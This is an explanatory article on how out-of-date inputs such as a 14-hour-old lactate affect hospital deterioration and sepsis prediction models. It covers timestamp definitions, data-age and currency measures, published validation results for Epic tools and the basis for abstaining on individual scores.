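# Selective prediction and abstention in clinical models whose inputs are out of date

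## Clinical prediction models and the inputs they receive

A clinical prediction model is a program that uses a patient's recorded data to estimate the probability of a present or future condition. Hospitals run these models inside the electronic health record, the database in which staff document care. Some models warn of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Others flag ward patients who may soon need intensive care, or estimate which patients will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. Many recalculate their output for every patient in the hospital every hour or every few minutes, even if no new blood tests have been done. A score with a current timestamp can therefore be based on measurements from the night before.

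Selective prediction lets a system withhold some of its outputs, usually those it is most likely to get wrong. The hard part is choosing which ones to withhold. Withholding an output is usually called abstention, so a system that computes 1,000 scores and releases 940 has abstained on 60.

The example throughout is an invented patient on a general ward. Every hour, the hospital's model estimates each adult inpatient's risk of death or transfer to intensive care within the next 24 hours, and it alerts staff if the risk reaches 10%. The system requests her score at 14:00, the query time. Her last heart rate is 20 minutes old. Her last lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, was a normal 1.4 mmol/L, but it dates from midnight, 14 hours earlier. The model estimates her risk at 7%, so it sends no alert.

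### From the bedside to the alert

When a nurse enters a patient's pulse or a monitor sends it, a database stores the value with a timestamp. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how stored data usually reach a prediction model. A schedule or an event, such as a new laboratory result, triggers a request. A query extracts the patient's data from the database, and software converts them to a standard format and sends them to a prediction service. The service prepares the data, runs the model and returns a number, which the record system displays as an alert or a flag on the chart. The extraction and preparation should exactly repeat what the developers did when they built the model.

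The old lactate enters the model's input during data preparation. The database stores timed events, such as a lactate at 00:00 and a pulse at 13:40, but many models take a snapshot, a single row with one cell for each variable. The lactate cell has to be filled for every hourly score, commonly by copying the last recorded value, so by 14:00 the midnight sample has been used in about fourteen scores. Unless the developers add a column for the value's age, the model receives only the 1.4, and the same result from ten minutes ago would produce the same score.

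Most deployed models combine inputs that go out of date at very different rates. The second version of the sepsis model sold by Epic Systems, a large American vendor of medical record software, uses age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, medications and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Unlike a heart rate, age and old diagnoses stay current for months. Staff do not update the short-lived inputs on a fixed schedule. Which tests a patient gets depends heavily on her condition and on hospital procedure, as Albu and colleagues point out. A doctor who thinks the patient looks well has little reason to repeat a lactate test, so the absence of a new result is itself evidence about her condition. This is called informative observation.

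Outdated values are only one reason a model's inputs may not match the patient's condition. Staff also enter observations late, devices malfunction, and software updates introduce bugs. Albu and colleagues warn that even careful data cleaning can cause problems. If researchers correct errors in the training data by hand but nobody can reproduce those corrections in live use, the model learns from accurate values and then receives faulty ones.

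### Measures of a good score

The 10% in the example is the alert threshold, the lowest risk at which the system alerts. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 adult inpatients at 14:00, and 20 of them will die or move to intensive care within a day. If the model gives 12 of those 20 a risk of 10% or more, its sensitivity is 12 out of 20, or 60%. If it also gives 48 other patients a risk of 10% or more, 12 of its 60 alerts are correct, so its positive predictive value is 20%. With a threshold of 5%, the system would alert for the patient at 7% and catch more of the 20, but it would also produce more false alerts.

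The rate of 20 in 1,000 is an assumption, and real rates vary a good deal with the hospital and the definition of an event. *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring Equipped With an Early Warning System* gives an expected rate of death or transfer to intensive care of 2–6% among ward patients. *Prospective, multicenter validation of the deep learning-based cardiac arrest risk management system* reports 0.90 cardiac arrests and 6.44 unplanned transfers per 1,000 admissions at four South Korean teaching hospitals.

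The most widely reported measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), needs no threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, while a model with an AUROC of 0.79 orders 79% of such pairs correctly. The South Korean system, DeepCARS, is reasonably comparable to the invented ward model. It reached an AUROC of 0.869 in 55,083 patients, compared with 0.767 for the National Early Warning Score, which adds up points based on vital signs.

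AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged, but a system that alerts at 10% would then issue almost no alerts. AUROC therefore doesn't measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 14 of 200 patients with a predicted risk of 7% should deteriorate. If 28 do, the model has predicted half their actual risk. If it also halves higher risks, staff who think they are acting at a 10% risk are acting at 20%.

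Two other measures, the Brier score and log loss, compare each predicted probability with the outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which is coded 1 for an event and 0 for none. If the patient at 7% goes to intensive care that night, her score is (1 − 0.07)², or 0.86; if she stays well, it is 0.07², or about 0.005. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual outcome. Hers is −ln 0.07 = 2.66 if she deteriorates and −ln 0.93 = 0.07 if she does not. Analysts average both measures over all cases, and lower is better. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A patient who deteriorates after a predicted risk of 0.1% has a log loss of 6.9, whereas the Brier score for one case cannot exceed 1.

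### Three problems with one name

People call a prediction "stale" for reasons that have little to do with one another and call for different repairs.

The 14-hour-old lactate is a stale input if it is older than its shelf life, the longest age at which the hospital still accepts a lactate for this purpose. An input can be stale even when the model is new and the patient is typical. Subtracting the collection time from 14:00 is enough to detect the problem, and a new blood test fixes it.

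An outdated model can perform worse even on current inputs, because patients or medical practice have changed since its training. In an early study at a tertiary academic hospital, researchers built a system to predict which tests and treatments doctors would order for newly admitted patients. They trained it on different slices of the records from 2009 to 2012 and tested it on admissions in 2013. The system had an AUROC of 0.91 and recovered 52% of actual orders when trained on one month of data from 2012, compared with 0.88 and 43% when trained on twelve months from 2009. Training on all four years was no better than training on the latest data alone, unless the researchers gave older records less weight, with a half-life of about four months. That half-life probably does not apply to a model that predicts cardiac arrest on a ward, because orders follow guidelines and local habit, which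 change faster than the link between a fast heart rate and cardiac arrest.

*Predicting individual patient and hospital-level discharge using machine learning*, a later study of another task, also found little value in a long training history. Its forecasts of hospital discharges improved as the training period grew from one month to about twelve and then levelled off, with AUROC changing by less than 1% between 12 and 24 months. A hospital knows its model's age from the training date, but finding out whether practice has changed since then requires comparing recent predictions with recent outcomes.

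Dataset shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It can come from change over time or from patients of a kind that was rare or absent in the training data. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of the latter from Duke University's hospitals. Among general inpatients at three of them, Epic's readmission model had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.76, and 10–12% of patients were readmitted. Among 467 patients on antibiotic infusions outside the hospital, 20% were readmitted and the AUROC was 0.51, about the same as chance. Some of that drop may reflect how alike these patients are, since a model has less to distinguish them by when all of them are fairly ill, but the score is of little use to their doctors either way.

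Whole hospitals can differ from the training data in the same way. The first version of Epic's sepsis model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Patel and colleagues obtained figures for nine networked hospitals, where the model's AUROC ranged from 0.72 at a site where 4% of admissions had sepsis to 0.54 at one where 12% did.

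Timestamps alone can identify only stale inputs. The readmission score of a patient on home antibiotics is worthless even if every value in her chart is five minutes old, but an age check would pass it.

### How well deployed models do

Widely used models rank patients only moderately well, even with the inputs hospitals normally supply. Patel and colleagues gathered 22 independent studies of prediction tools from Epic, which has about 41% of the American market for inpatient record systems. The studies covered more than 2.3 million patients at 34 sites.

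| Epic tool | Studies | Pooled AUROC | Epic's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | 7 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis Model | 3 | 0.65 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Unplanned Readmission Model | 5 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| End-of-Life Care Index | 3 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Risk of Patient No-Show | 2 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Of the five models, the Deterioration Index is the most similar to the invented ward model and the only one that roughly matched the vendor's claim. Even at 0.79, it produces many false alerts. In one large study of surgical inpatients, an alert threshold of 41 points caught half of the deteriorating patients, with a positive predictive value of 6%. A threshold of 54 points caught 24% of them, with a positive predictive value of 14%.

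The averages are also a poor guide to any particular hospital. Results for the Deterioration Index ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, far more variation than chance would produce. Most of the studies reported no calibration figures, which is a problem for anyone who wants to alert at a stated probability. Patel and colleagues suspect that their pooled values are, if anything, too high, because poor results are less likely to be published.

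Epic responded in a statement to TechTarget (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*) that the studies had largely tested its first-generation models. It pointed to a validation of its current sepsis model at four health systems, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which supports Epic's main point. Across 227,091 hospital encounters, the second version, tuned to each site's records, had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. But in August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 organisations still ran the old model, while 95 used the new one.

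The new model still has some of the old model's problems. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged encounters were sepsis cases. The threshold needed to reach that sensitivity was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that used another's threshold could miss most of its cases or be overwhelmed by alerts.

Wong and colleagues also did something close to abstention. On Epic's advice, they discarded scores from the first hour of a patient's evaluation if no blood count was available yet, because such scores had varied too much in Epic's internal tests. This removed from the analysis patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count yet. They made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at one health system and 30.1% at another. The published AUROC covers only the remaining encounters, so it does not measure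 how the lack of a score affected the excluded patients.

The sepsis model's measured performance depends as much on how one counts cases as on which version one tests. The headline figures treat a whole hospital stay as one case and typically judge it by its highest score. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) applied that method to 31,951 stays in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston and got an AUROC of 0.86, with 6 false alerts for each true one. When they went through the same stays hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each prediction, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

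Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop when they assessed single predictions, to between 0.75 and 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon. Much of the difference may be because the Tufts team used the version of the model without local tuning and averaged results computed separately for each hour of the stay. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a ward model that runs every hour, because it gives each patient 24 scores a day and any decision to abstain applies to a single score.

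## How the age of clinical data is defined and measured

The hospital's software calculates the age of the ward patient's lactate by subtracting an earlier time from 14:00. The record of a blood test contains several earlier times, and hers give ages between 12 hours 45 minutes and 14 hours 30 minutes. The range is small because the laboratory was quick. When a result takes half a day to come back, the choice of time determines whether the value looks fresh or old.

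### The timestamps on one blood test

The table shows how her test might have gone. The last column names the matching field in FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard format hospital systems use to exchange records. FHIR stores a test result or a vital sign as a record called an Observation.

| Event | Time | Elapsed by 14:00 | Field in the FHIR Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
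| A doctor orders the test | 23:30 | 14 h 30 min | None; the order is a separate record |
| A nurse draws the blood | 00:00 | 14 h | effectiveDateTime |
| The analyser produces the result | 00:40 | 13 h 20 min | None; needs an extension |
| The laboratory verifies and files the result | 00:55 | 13 h 5 min | issued |
| The result reaches the model's database | 01:15 | 12 h 45 min | None; the hospital has to log it |
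| The system requests the score | 14:00 | 0 | None; the hospital has to log it |

HL7, which publishes the FHIR data standard, defines an observation's effective time as the time that is clinically relevant. For laboratory tests, this is when the specimen was collected, according to *Measurements and simple assertions*, a guide to FHIR from the record vendor Allscripts. The issued field holds the time at which the current version of the result became available. An early draft of the standard did not specify who it had to be available to. In response to HL7's change request *FHIR 7152*, a committee voted 10 to 0 to specify that it meant care providers, typically after the result had been reviewed and verified. The committee left earlier times, such as the analyser's, to be recorded in extensions, which are optional additions to the format.

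FHIR records also have a lastUpdated time, which shows when the stored record last changed. The software company Medplum notes in its documentation that this time can equal the issued time for a result that needs no review. For reviewed results the two can differ, because an edit of no clinical importance may change the record. If a clerk corrected a ward code at 13:50, a developer who measures age from lastUpdated could treat the midnight lactate as ten minutes old at 14:00.

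Some effective times are also vague. Under FHIR, an effective time should include at least a date, so at 14:00 a lactate recorded with only today's date could be anywhere from 0 to 14 hours old. Other results cover a period. For example, the urine in a 24-hour collection is already about 12 hours old on average when the collection ends.

Age should be measured from collection time because the blood sample reflects the patient's condition at midnight, when it was drawn. If the laboratory had not reported the 1.4 until 13:50, the result would have been new to the ward but still 14 hours out of date as a measure of her circulation. The time between collection and availability measures the hospital's delay. A long delay means the laboratory or the data feed needs work, but when the delay is short and the result is old, as here, the patient needs another blood draw.

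In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) advise developers to distinguish the times of collection, result generation and availability, which can be hours apart. Albu and colleagues recommend extracting both the clinically relevant time and the recording time wherever they differ. One of their examples is a bedside delirium assessment that staff write up at the end of the day.

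Even the collection time shows only when a substance was at the measured level in the blood. Yang and colleagues point out that creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear, can take hours to days to rise after the kidneys begin to fail. A creatinine level from five minutes ago may therefore reflect yesterday's kidney function. Timestamps don't capture this lag because it is a property of the marker.

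### Age, delay and the age of information

For a formal definition, call the query time q. Each stored value has a collection time c and a time r at which it became available to the model. The model may use only values with r no later than q. Among those, it takes the one with the latest c, and the data age is

a = q − c.

The delay is r − c, so the age is the sum of the delay and the time the value has since spent waiting in the database:

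a = (r − c) + (q − r).

For the lactate this gives 1 hour 15 minutes plus 12 hours 45 minutes, or 14 hours.

The definition uses the most recently collected value, which may not be the last to arrive. Suppose a nurse sends a lactate sample to the central laboratory at 12:00 and runs another on a bedside analyser at 13:00. The bedside result arrives within minutes, and the laboratory result arrives at 13:45. Software that keeps the last value to arrive would replace the 13:00 lactate with the one from 12:00.

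Communications engineers have studied the same problem since networks began to carry readings from remote sensors. *The Age of Information* (2016) defines the age at time t as t − u(t), where u(t) is the timestamp of the most recently received update. *Privacy Leakage in Discrete Time Updating Systems* (2022) states explicitly that when updates arrive out of order, the freshest one received sets the age. Both works use "age of information" only for this quantity's average over time. Costa, Codreanu and Ephremides (2015), in *On The Age Of Information In Status Update Systems With Packet Management*, added the peak age, the value reached just before a new update arrives.

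The age follows a sawtooth pattern over time. It rises by one hour per hour and drops when a result comes in, but only to that result's own delay. If a ward draws lactates every 12 hours and each result takes an hour to reach the model, the age ranges from 1 to 13 hours and averages 7. Halving the delay to 30 minutes lowers the average to 6.5 hours. Drawing blood every 6 hours, with the original delay, lowers it to 4. A hospital that buys a faster laboratory interface may therefore find that its model's inputs are hardly any fresher. *The Age of Information* makes the general point that timely updating is a different goal from minimum delay.

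Average data age describes a service over days or weeks, so it is useful for dashboards and purchasing decisions. Deciding whether to withhold a single score requires the age of the data at the time of that query. On a ward where the average is 7 hours, one patient's lactate result can still be 14 hours old, and her score may be wrong as a result.

*The Age of Information* recommends that a link send its newest update first and discard older ones still in the queue. If a hospital feed came back after a two-hour failure and sent its backlog in order of arrival, the model would first receive values from the start of the failure. Discarding the older values is safe only if they add nothing to the newest one. A model that uses trends needs them, and they belong in the patient's record anyway, so the feed can send the newest values first and the older ones afterward.

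Two variants of the measure account for factors that elapsed time alone leaves out. *The Cost of Delay in Status Updates and their Value* (2018) replaces hours with a penalty that rises with age along a chosen curve. The curve can be steep for a heart rate and almost flat for a blood group, but someone has to choose it, ideally using data on how prediction error grows with age. *Relative Age of Information* (2019) treats an update as stale only once the source has generated a newer one. By that standard the midnight lactate is still current, because nobody has drawn another. This is misleading for a patient whose circulation changes whether or not anyone takes blood, but the measure is useful for detecting a broken feed. If the laboratory holds a result from 10:00 and the model still uses the one from midnight, something between them has failed.

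### Shelf life depends on the variable, the patient and the use

The same age in hours matters more for variables that change quickly. A lactate level can double in a few hours, while a blood group result from ten years ago is as good as one from this morning.

How long a measurement of the same variable stays current also depends on the setting, the patient and the purpose. In *Not All Memories Age the Same*, Karhade (2026) gives the example of a blood pressure reading, which stays current for hours in intensive care and for months in an outpatient clinic. Within one intensive care unit, a septic patient's reading may be out of date in minutes and a stable surgical patient's in hours. A blood pressure from a yearly clinic visit is a reasonable input for a ten-year estimate of heart disease risk, but if the same patient comes into hospital a week later, it is useless for predicting whether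 she will need intensive care by the next day.

Karhade defines "shelf life" statistically, as the characteristic time until a meaningfully different value replaces the current one. A new reading close to the old one counts as reinforcement, which confirms the value and restarts the clock. The hospital's shelf life is a policy, so the hospital must also decide how many outdated values to tolerate. If lactates changed meaningfully at a constant rate, after 24 hours on average, 10% of them would be out of date after 2.5 hours and half after about 17. A hospital might reasonably use the 2.5-hour limit for an alert that can send a patient to intensive care, and the 17-hour limit for a summary for next month's audit.

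Karhade proposes using patient records to learn how long each variable's values stay current, based on how often staff observe the variable and how much it changes between observations. Tests on 107 Wikipedia articles and 1,163 simulated patient records gave some support for treating variables separately. Applying one decay curve to every kind of fact made retrieval of relevant facts 18 times worse than retrieval without time weighting. In nine of ten groups of clinical variables, a value that had already gone unchanged for a long time was less likely to change soon. But how simulated patients change depends on their programmers' choices, so neither result establishes how long a lactate measurement stays current on a real ward.

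Real records would introduce two errors that bias the estimated shelf life in opposite directions and may not cancel out. Records show a change only when someone next measures the value, so they overstate how long the old value was correct. If lactate is measured at midnight, rises at 02:00 and is next measured at 14:00, the method records a lifetime of 14 hours for a value that was correct for two. Repeat tests also come disproportionately from patients whose values are changing (informative observation), so a shelf life learned from them may be too short for other patients.

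One of Karhade's rules would be unsafe in a hospital. It requires a value's shelf life to be at least as long as the typical interval between measurements of similar variables in that setting, on the grounds that a value cannot be stale before a newer one could have arrived. But decisions about abstention have to account for values that expire before their replacements arrive. On a ward that measures lactate once a day, day-old lactates would count as current under this rule only because staff rarely measure lactate.

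### Currency formulas

A shelf life classifies a value as either current or expired. Data quality researchers have also proposed scores, usually called "currency", that fall gradually from 1 to 0 as a value ages. *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026) collects 60 measures of medical data quality, including four currency formulas by different researchers. The collection is meant for judging training and test data, but the formulas work equally well on a live input.

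The one by Ballou and colleagues is

C = [max(0, 1 − a/T)]^s,

where a is the age, T is the value's assumed valid lifetime and s is a whole number that controls the shape of the decline. With s = 1 the score falls in a straight line and reaches zero when the lifetime runs out. Higher values of s make it drop faster at the start.

The formula by Li and colleagues adds volatility, V, a number that expresses how readily the value changes:

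C = max(0, (1 − a/T) × e^(−V)).

For the 14-hour-old lactate, take V = 0.5, so that e^(−V) is about 0.61. If a lactate stays valid for 6 hours, 1 − 14/6 is negative and the score is 0. With a lifetime of 24 hours, 1 − 14/24 is about 0.42, and multiplying by 0.61 gives a score of about 0.25. Only the assumed lifetime differs between the two calculations, and Becker and colleagues warn that this parameter is both influential and prone to error.

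The other two formulas never reach zero. Hinrichs uses C = 1/(U × a + 1), where U is how often the value needs updating. Heinrich and colleagues use C = e^(−λa), where λ is the decline rate for each variable, and interpret C as the probability that the value is still valid. All four formulas can be compared on the lactate if U is one update per lifetime and λ is set so that half of all values have expired by the end of that lifetime.

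| Formula | Lifetime 6 hours | Lifetime 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ballou, s = 1 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Ballou, s = 2 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Li, V = 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Hinrichs | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Heinrich | 0.20 | 0.67 |

The choice of formula matters almost as much as the lifetime. A hospital that ignored inputs scoring below 0.3 would reject the lactate value under Li's formula but accept it under Hinrichs's, whichever of the two lifetimes it used.

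At age zero, Li's formula gives e^(−V), so a lactate that has just been drawn scores 0.61, while a value with no volatility still scores 0.70 after 30% of its lifetime. The scores of different variables are therefore not comparable. The formula also needs a complete history of updates to calculate volatility. A patient with a single lactate has no such history, so the hospital would have to estimate the volatility from other patients.

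In Heinrich's formula, the decline rate λ must use the same time unit as the data's age, whether seconds, hours or days, and this is easy to get wrong. Becker and colleagues applied the formula to PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 heart tracings, and got a currency score of 0.36 with a decline rate of 10⁻⁹. For a single value with that score, a rate ten times higher would give less than 0.0001. They stress that there are no agreed thresholds for good and bad scores, and probably none that would suit every use.

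The formulas by Ballou and Li measure a value's age from its "last update." In a hospital database, a programmer might take that to mean the time of the last edit, but the calculation is sound only if it uses the collection time.

### Combining the ages of many inputs

A prediction uses dozens of inputs, each with its own age. Suppose the ward model had only five inputs, with the shelf lives below. The importance column gives each input's share of the model's predictive power, averaged over many patients.

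| Input | Age at 14:00 | Shelf life | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 20 min | 4 h | 35% |
| Breathing rate | 20 min | 4 h | 30% |
| Creatinine | 8 h | 24 h | 10% |
| White cell count | 8 h | 24 h | 10% |
| Lactate | 14 h | 6 h | 15% |

The simplest summary is the age of the oldest input, 14 hours. *Age of Broadcast and Collection in Spatially Distributed Wireless Networks* (2022) defines a similar measure, the age of collection, as the age of the oldest reading a base station holds from its many transmitters. The oldest input to most clinical models is usually a diagnosis from years ago, so the measure would need adjusting for them. One can do this by dividing each input's age by its shelf life. The lactate then has the highest ratio, 14/6 or about 2.3.

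Counting inputs past their shelf life gives 1 of 5, or 20%. Weighting the count by importance gives 15%.

These summaries respond differently when measurements stop updating. If the patient's bedside monitor had come loose at 05:00, her heart rate and breathing rate would be 9 hours old. The oldest input would still be the 14-hour lactate, and the highest ratio would still be 2.3, since 9/4 is 2.25, so neither measure would change. But the share past shelf life would rise from 20% to 60%, and the weighted share from 15% to 80%. A maximum is good for detecting one outdated input but poor for detecting that others have become outdated too.

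Average age has the opposite weakness. When the monitor is working, the importance-weighted average is 3.9 hours, which seems acceptable but gives no sign of how old the lactate is.

Importance weights can also mislead because they are averages over patients. Lactate may have an importance of 15% overall, but for a patient with a predicted risk of 7% and an alert threshold of 10%, a new lactate result could determine whether the alert is sent. Counts of stale inputs can mislead because creatinine and white cells are often measured from the same blood draw, so one missed draw makes both inputs stale.

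A model can also learn its own summary of how old its inputs are. Zakeri, Nguyen and Juntti (2026), in *Resource-Efficient Wi-Fi CSI-Based Sensing via Exploiting the Age of Samples*, built a system that identifies people and their movements from disturbances in a Wi-Fi signal. Because samples arrive irregularly, the system measures each one's age at the moment of decision, converts the ages into numbers between 0 and 1, and averages them. It then uses the average to scale the features extracted from the signal. The method uses 768 additional parameters in a model of about 208,000, and it beat an earlier time-aware method at identifying people by more than 10 percentage points. The same gain can't be assumed for lactate tests because, unlike Wi-Fi samples, they are ordered for a reason. A nurse also can't tell from a learned summary which measurements to repeat.

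Becker and colleagues suggest combining quality scores with either a weighted average or a traffic light, which requires each score to meet its own minimum. Both methods can also be applied to ages. The traffic light suits abstention better because it shows which input failed. A hospital should store the individual ages whatever summary it displays, because a stale lactate requires a new blood test, while a stale heart rate may mean that someone needs to reattach a sensor.

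### Hard cases

Staff often record vital signs late. Suppose a nurse counts a pulse at 10:00 and enters it at 13:50. If he sets the time back to 10:00, the pulse's age at 14:00 is correctly calculated as 4 hours, and the delay between measurement and entry as 3 hours 50 minutes. If he accepts the time that the form fills in, the pulse appears to be 10 minutes old at 14:00, and no later calculation can recover its actual age.

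Correct backdating creates a different problem for researchers. If they rebuild the patient's data as of noon from collection times alone, they include a pulse that was not in the system until 13:50, so the model trains on information it will not have in use. Procedure codes are an extreme case because, according to Albu and colleagues, staff generally register them for billing after the procedure, sometimes at the end of the admission. Researchers need to use availability time to decide which values to include and collection time to calculate how old those values were.

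Correcting a result does not change the age of the data. Suppose the laboratory discovers at 09:00 that it mixed up two tubes and changes the midnight lactate from 1.4 to 4.1. FHIR marks the result as amended and gives the new version a new issued time. At 14:00 the data age is still 14 hours, because the blood sample is the same, although the 4.1 has been available for only five hours. Every score between 01:15 and 09:00 used the 1.4. Yang and colleagues insist that final database values must not replace the values visible earlier, so an evaluation of the 06:00 score has to use the incorrect 1.4. That is impossible if the database has overwritten the old version, so the hospital needs to keep it.

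Copied text can make a value look newer than it is. If a doctor pastes "lactate 1.4" from the morning note into one written at 12:00, a program reading the notes at 14:00 may conclude that the lactate is two hours old. Karhade's scheme would make the error worse, because it would treat the identical value in a new place as reinforcement and reset its age. Searching for duplicates helps only partly, because, as Becker and colleagues caution, the search needs a clear definition of a duplicate and can flag legitimate repetition. For example, a second blood test that also gives 1.4 looks the same as a copy. The reliable remedy is to trace the number to a specimen with its own collection time. If that fails, the time of the note shows only that the value is at least two hours old.

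If a device's clock is wrong, the recorded collection time is wrong too. A bedside monitor whose clock is an hour fast stamps a pulse measured at 13:40 as 14:40. At 14:00 the reading's age comes out as minus 40 minutes, which any program can flag as an error. If the clock is only 15 minutes fast, the stamp is 13:55 and the age is 5 minutes instead of 20, which is plausible. Comparing the stamp with the time of receipt exposes both errors, because the server received the reading at 13:41, before its stamped collection time. Slow clocks are harder to detect because a monitor that is an hour behind makes current readings look an hour old, just as a slow network would. A delay of almost exactly 60 minutes on every reading from one device suggests that its clock is wrong.

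A value that nobody has measured has no age. Recording its age as zero would make it look new, and if the software fills the gap with a typical lactate, such as 1.2, it must not use the query time as that number's timestamp. Zakeri and colleagues handle the equivalent case in their Wi-Fi system by leaving the slot out, so it contributes neither a reading nor an age. A clinical model can do the same and add two inputs, a missing-value flag and the time since admission, because 30 hours without a lactate measurement is also informative.

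Before recording a value as never measured, the software should check the other timestamps and the other databases. If a test has an order but no collection time, a nurse has yet to collect the sample. If it has a collection time but no result, the laboratory has yet to report one. Albu and colleagues add that blood drawn a day or two before admission may belong to an outpatient visit, which many data extractions leave out. The model then treats a patient with a two-day-old lactate result as though she had none.

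## What old inputs do to a prediction

At 14:00 the ward model still uses the patient's midnight lactate of 1.4. The error in her score depends on how much her lactate could have changed since then and on why nobody has repeated the test. One of these factors can suggest a large error while the other suggests a small one.

### A value that drifts back to its average

A simple model of the drift assumes that lactate wanders around a long-run average, and that the correlation between two readings fades exponentially with the time between them. Statisticians call this an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. Let μ be the average, σ the standard deviation, x the old reading and a its age. The correlation between the old reading and the current value is

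ρ = e^(−a/τ),

where τ is the time it takes the correlation to fall to 0.37. Given the old reading, the current value follows a normal distribution with

mean = μ + ρ(x − μ) and standard deviation = σ√(1 − ρ²).

When the reading is new, ρ is close to 1, so the mean is close to x and the spread is small. As the reading ages, the mean returns to μ and the spread grows to σ.

For the ward patient, we assume an average lactate of 1.8 mmol/L, a standard deviation of 0.8 mmol/L and a τ of 8 hours, all invented values. The table shows what a reading of 1.4 mmol/L implies about her current lactate, counting anything above 2.5 mmol/L as raised.

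| Age of the 1.4 | Correlation | Expected lactate now | Standard deviation | Chance that it now exceeds 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.88 | 1.45 | 0.38 | 0.3% |
| 4 hours | 0.61 | 1.56 | 0.64 | 7% |
| 8 hours | 0.37 | 1.65 | 0.74 | 13% |
| 14 hours | 0.17 | 1.73 | 0.79 | 16% |
| 24 hours | 0.05 | 1.78 | 0.80 | 18% |
| No reading | 0 | 1.80 | 0.80 | 19% |

An hour after a blood draw that showed normal lactate, a raised lactate is very unlikely. After 14 hours the chance is 16%, nearly the same as for a patient whose lactate hasn't been measured. Most of the loss in predictive value happens in the first eight hours.

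Suppose patients who otherwise resemble her have a 7% risk of deteriorating if their current lactate is 2.5 or below, and a 30% risk if it is higher. With a one-hour-old reading, her risk averages 7.1%. With a 14-hour-old reading, it is 0.836 × 7% + 0.164 × 30%, or 10.8%, which is above the alert threshold. The ward model returns 7% in both cases because it does not use the age of the lactate reading.

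Old abnormal values cause the opposite error. If the midnight lactate had been 4.1, the chance of a current value above 2.5 would have fallen from almost 100% after one hour to 35% after 14 hours. A model that still treated the 4.1 as current would probably overstate her risk and might send a false alert.

Under the drift model, carrying the last reading forward eventually becomes less accurate than ignoring it. Averaged over patients, the squared error is 2σ²(1 − ρ) for copying the last reading and σ² for assuming the average of 1.8. Copying is worse once ρ drops below 0.5, which takes τ × ln 2, or about 5.5 hours. At 14 hours, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 1.03 mmol/L for the copied value and 0.80 for the average. The best estimate, which moves the old reading most of the way back to the average, has an error of 0.79, so by then the reading adds almost no accuracy.

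Clinical models rarely take a carried-forward value entirely at face value. A model learns how much weight to give lactate by training on records that mix new and old values. If it isn't given their ages, it can learn only one weight for all of them. In the drift model the appropriate weight is proportional to ρ, so a one-hour-old lactate should get about five times the weight of a 14-hour-old one. A single weight is therefore too low for new results and too high for old ones.

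The normal distribution is a simplification. With these parameters it puts about 1% of lactates below zero, which is impossible, and it makes very high values rarer than they are on real wards. Also, not every patient drifts back to the same average. Someone developing sepsis moves away from it, often steadily. The calculation also leaves out the patient's heart rate, which is only 20 minutes old. If the heart rate is normal and steady, the probability of a raised lactate is below 16%.

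### Carried-forward values in real recordings

For vital signs, researchers can measure the error in substituted readings directly by deleting real readings and comparing the substitutes with the originals. In *Missing data imputation techniques for wireless continuous vital signs monitoring* (2023), Van Rossum, Alves da Silva and colleagues used recordings from 52 surgical patients whose wearable sensors took a reading every minute. They cut 313,740 gaps of 5 to 60 minutes into uninterrupted stretches and filled them by five methods, including carrying the last value forward. Errors grew with the length of the gap for every vital sign.

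The most accurate method overall was to draw a straight line across the gap. Its median error for heart rate rose from 0.9 beats per minute in five-minute gaps to 2.6 in 60-minute gaps. A live model can't use this method, because the line ends at the first reading after the gap, which does not exist yet. Carrying the last reading forward needs only past data, but in the longest gaps it gave a worse estimate of the two-hour average and trend than leaving the gap empty.

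The errors were also largest where they could do the most harm. The substitutes for heart rate and breathing rate were least accurate in the stretches with the highest averages, while those for oxygen saturation were least accurate in the stretches with the lowest. All these gaps lasted an hour or less, and a heart rate error of two or three beats per minute will seldom change a risk score. The study did not measure the error from using a laboratory value that is half a day old.

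Forecasting studies cover longer intervals. Predicting a blood pressure six hours ahead is the same problem as estimating the current one from data that ended six hours ago. *PGP-Clinical-TimeKAN* (Nie, Chang and colleagues, 2026) forecasts six vital signs in 6,882 intensive care patients from the previous 24 hours of data. It reports errors as a fraction of each variable's interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of its values. The model's average error rose from 0.34 one hour ahead to 0.41 six hours ahead. Over the whole six hours it averaged 0.38, compared with 0.45 for carrying the last value forward.

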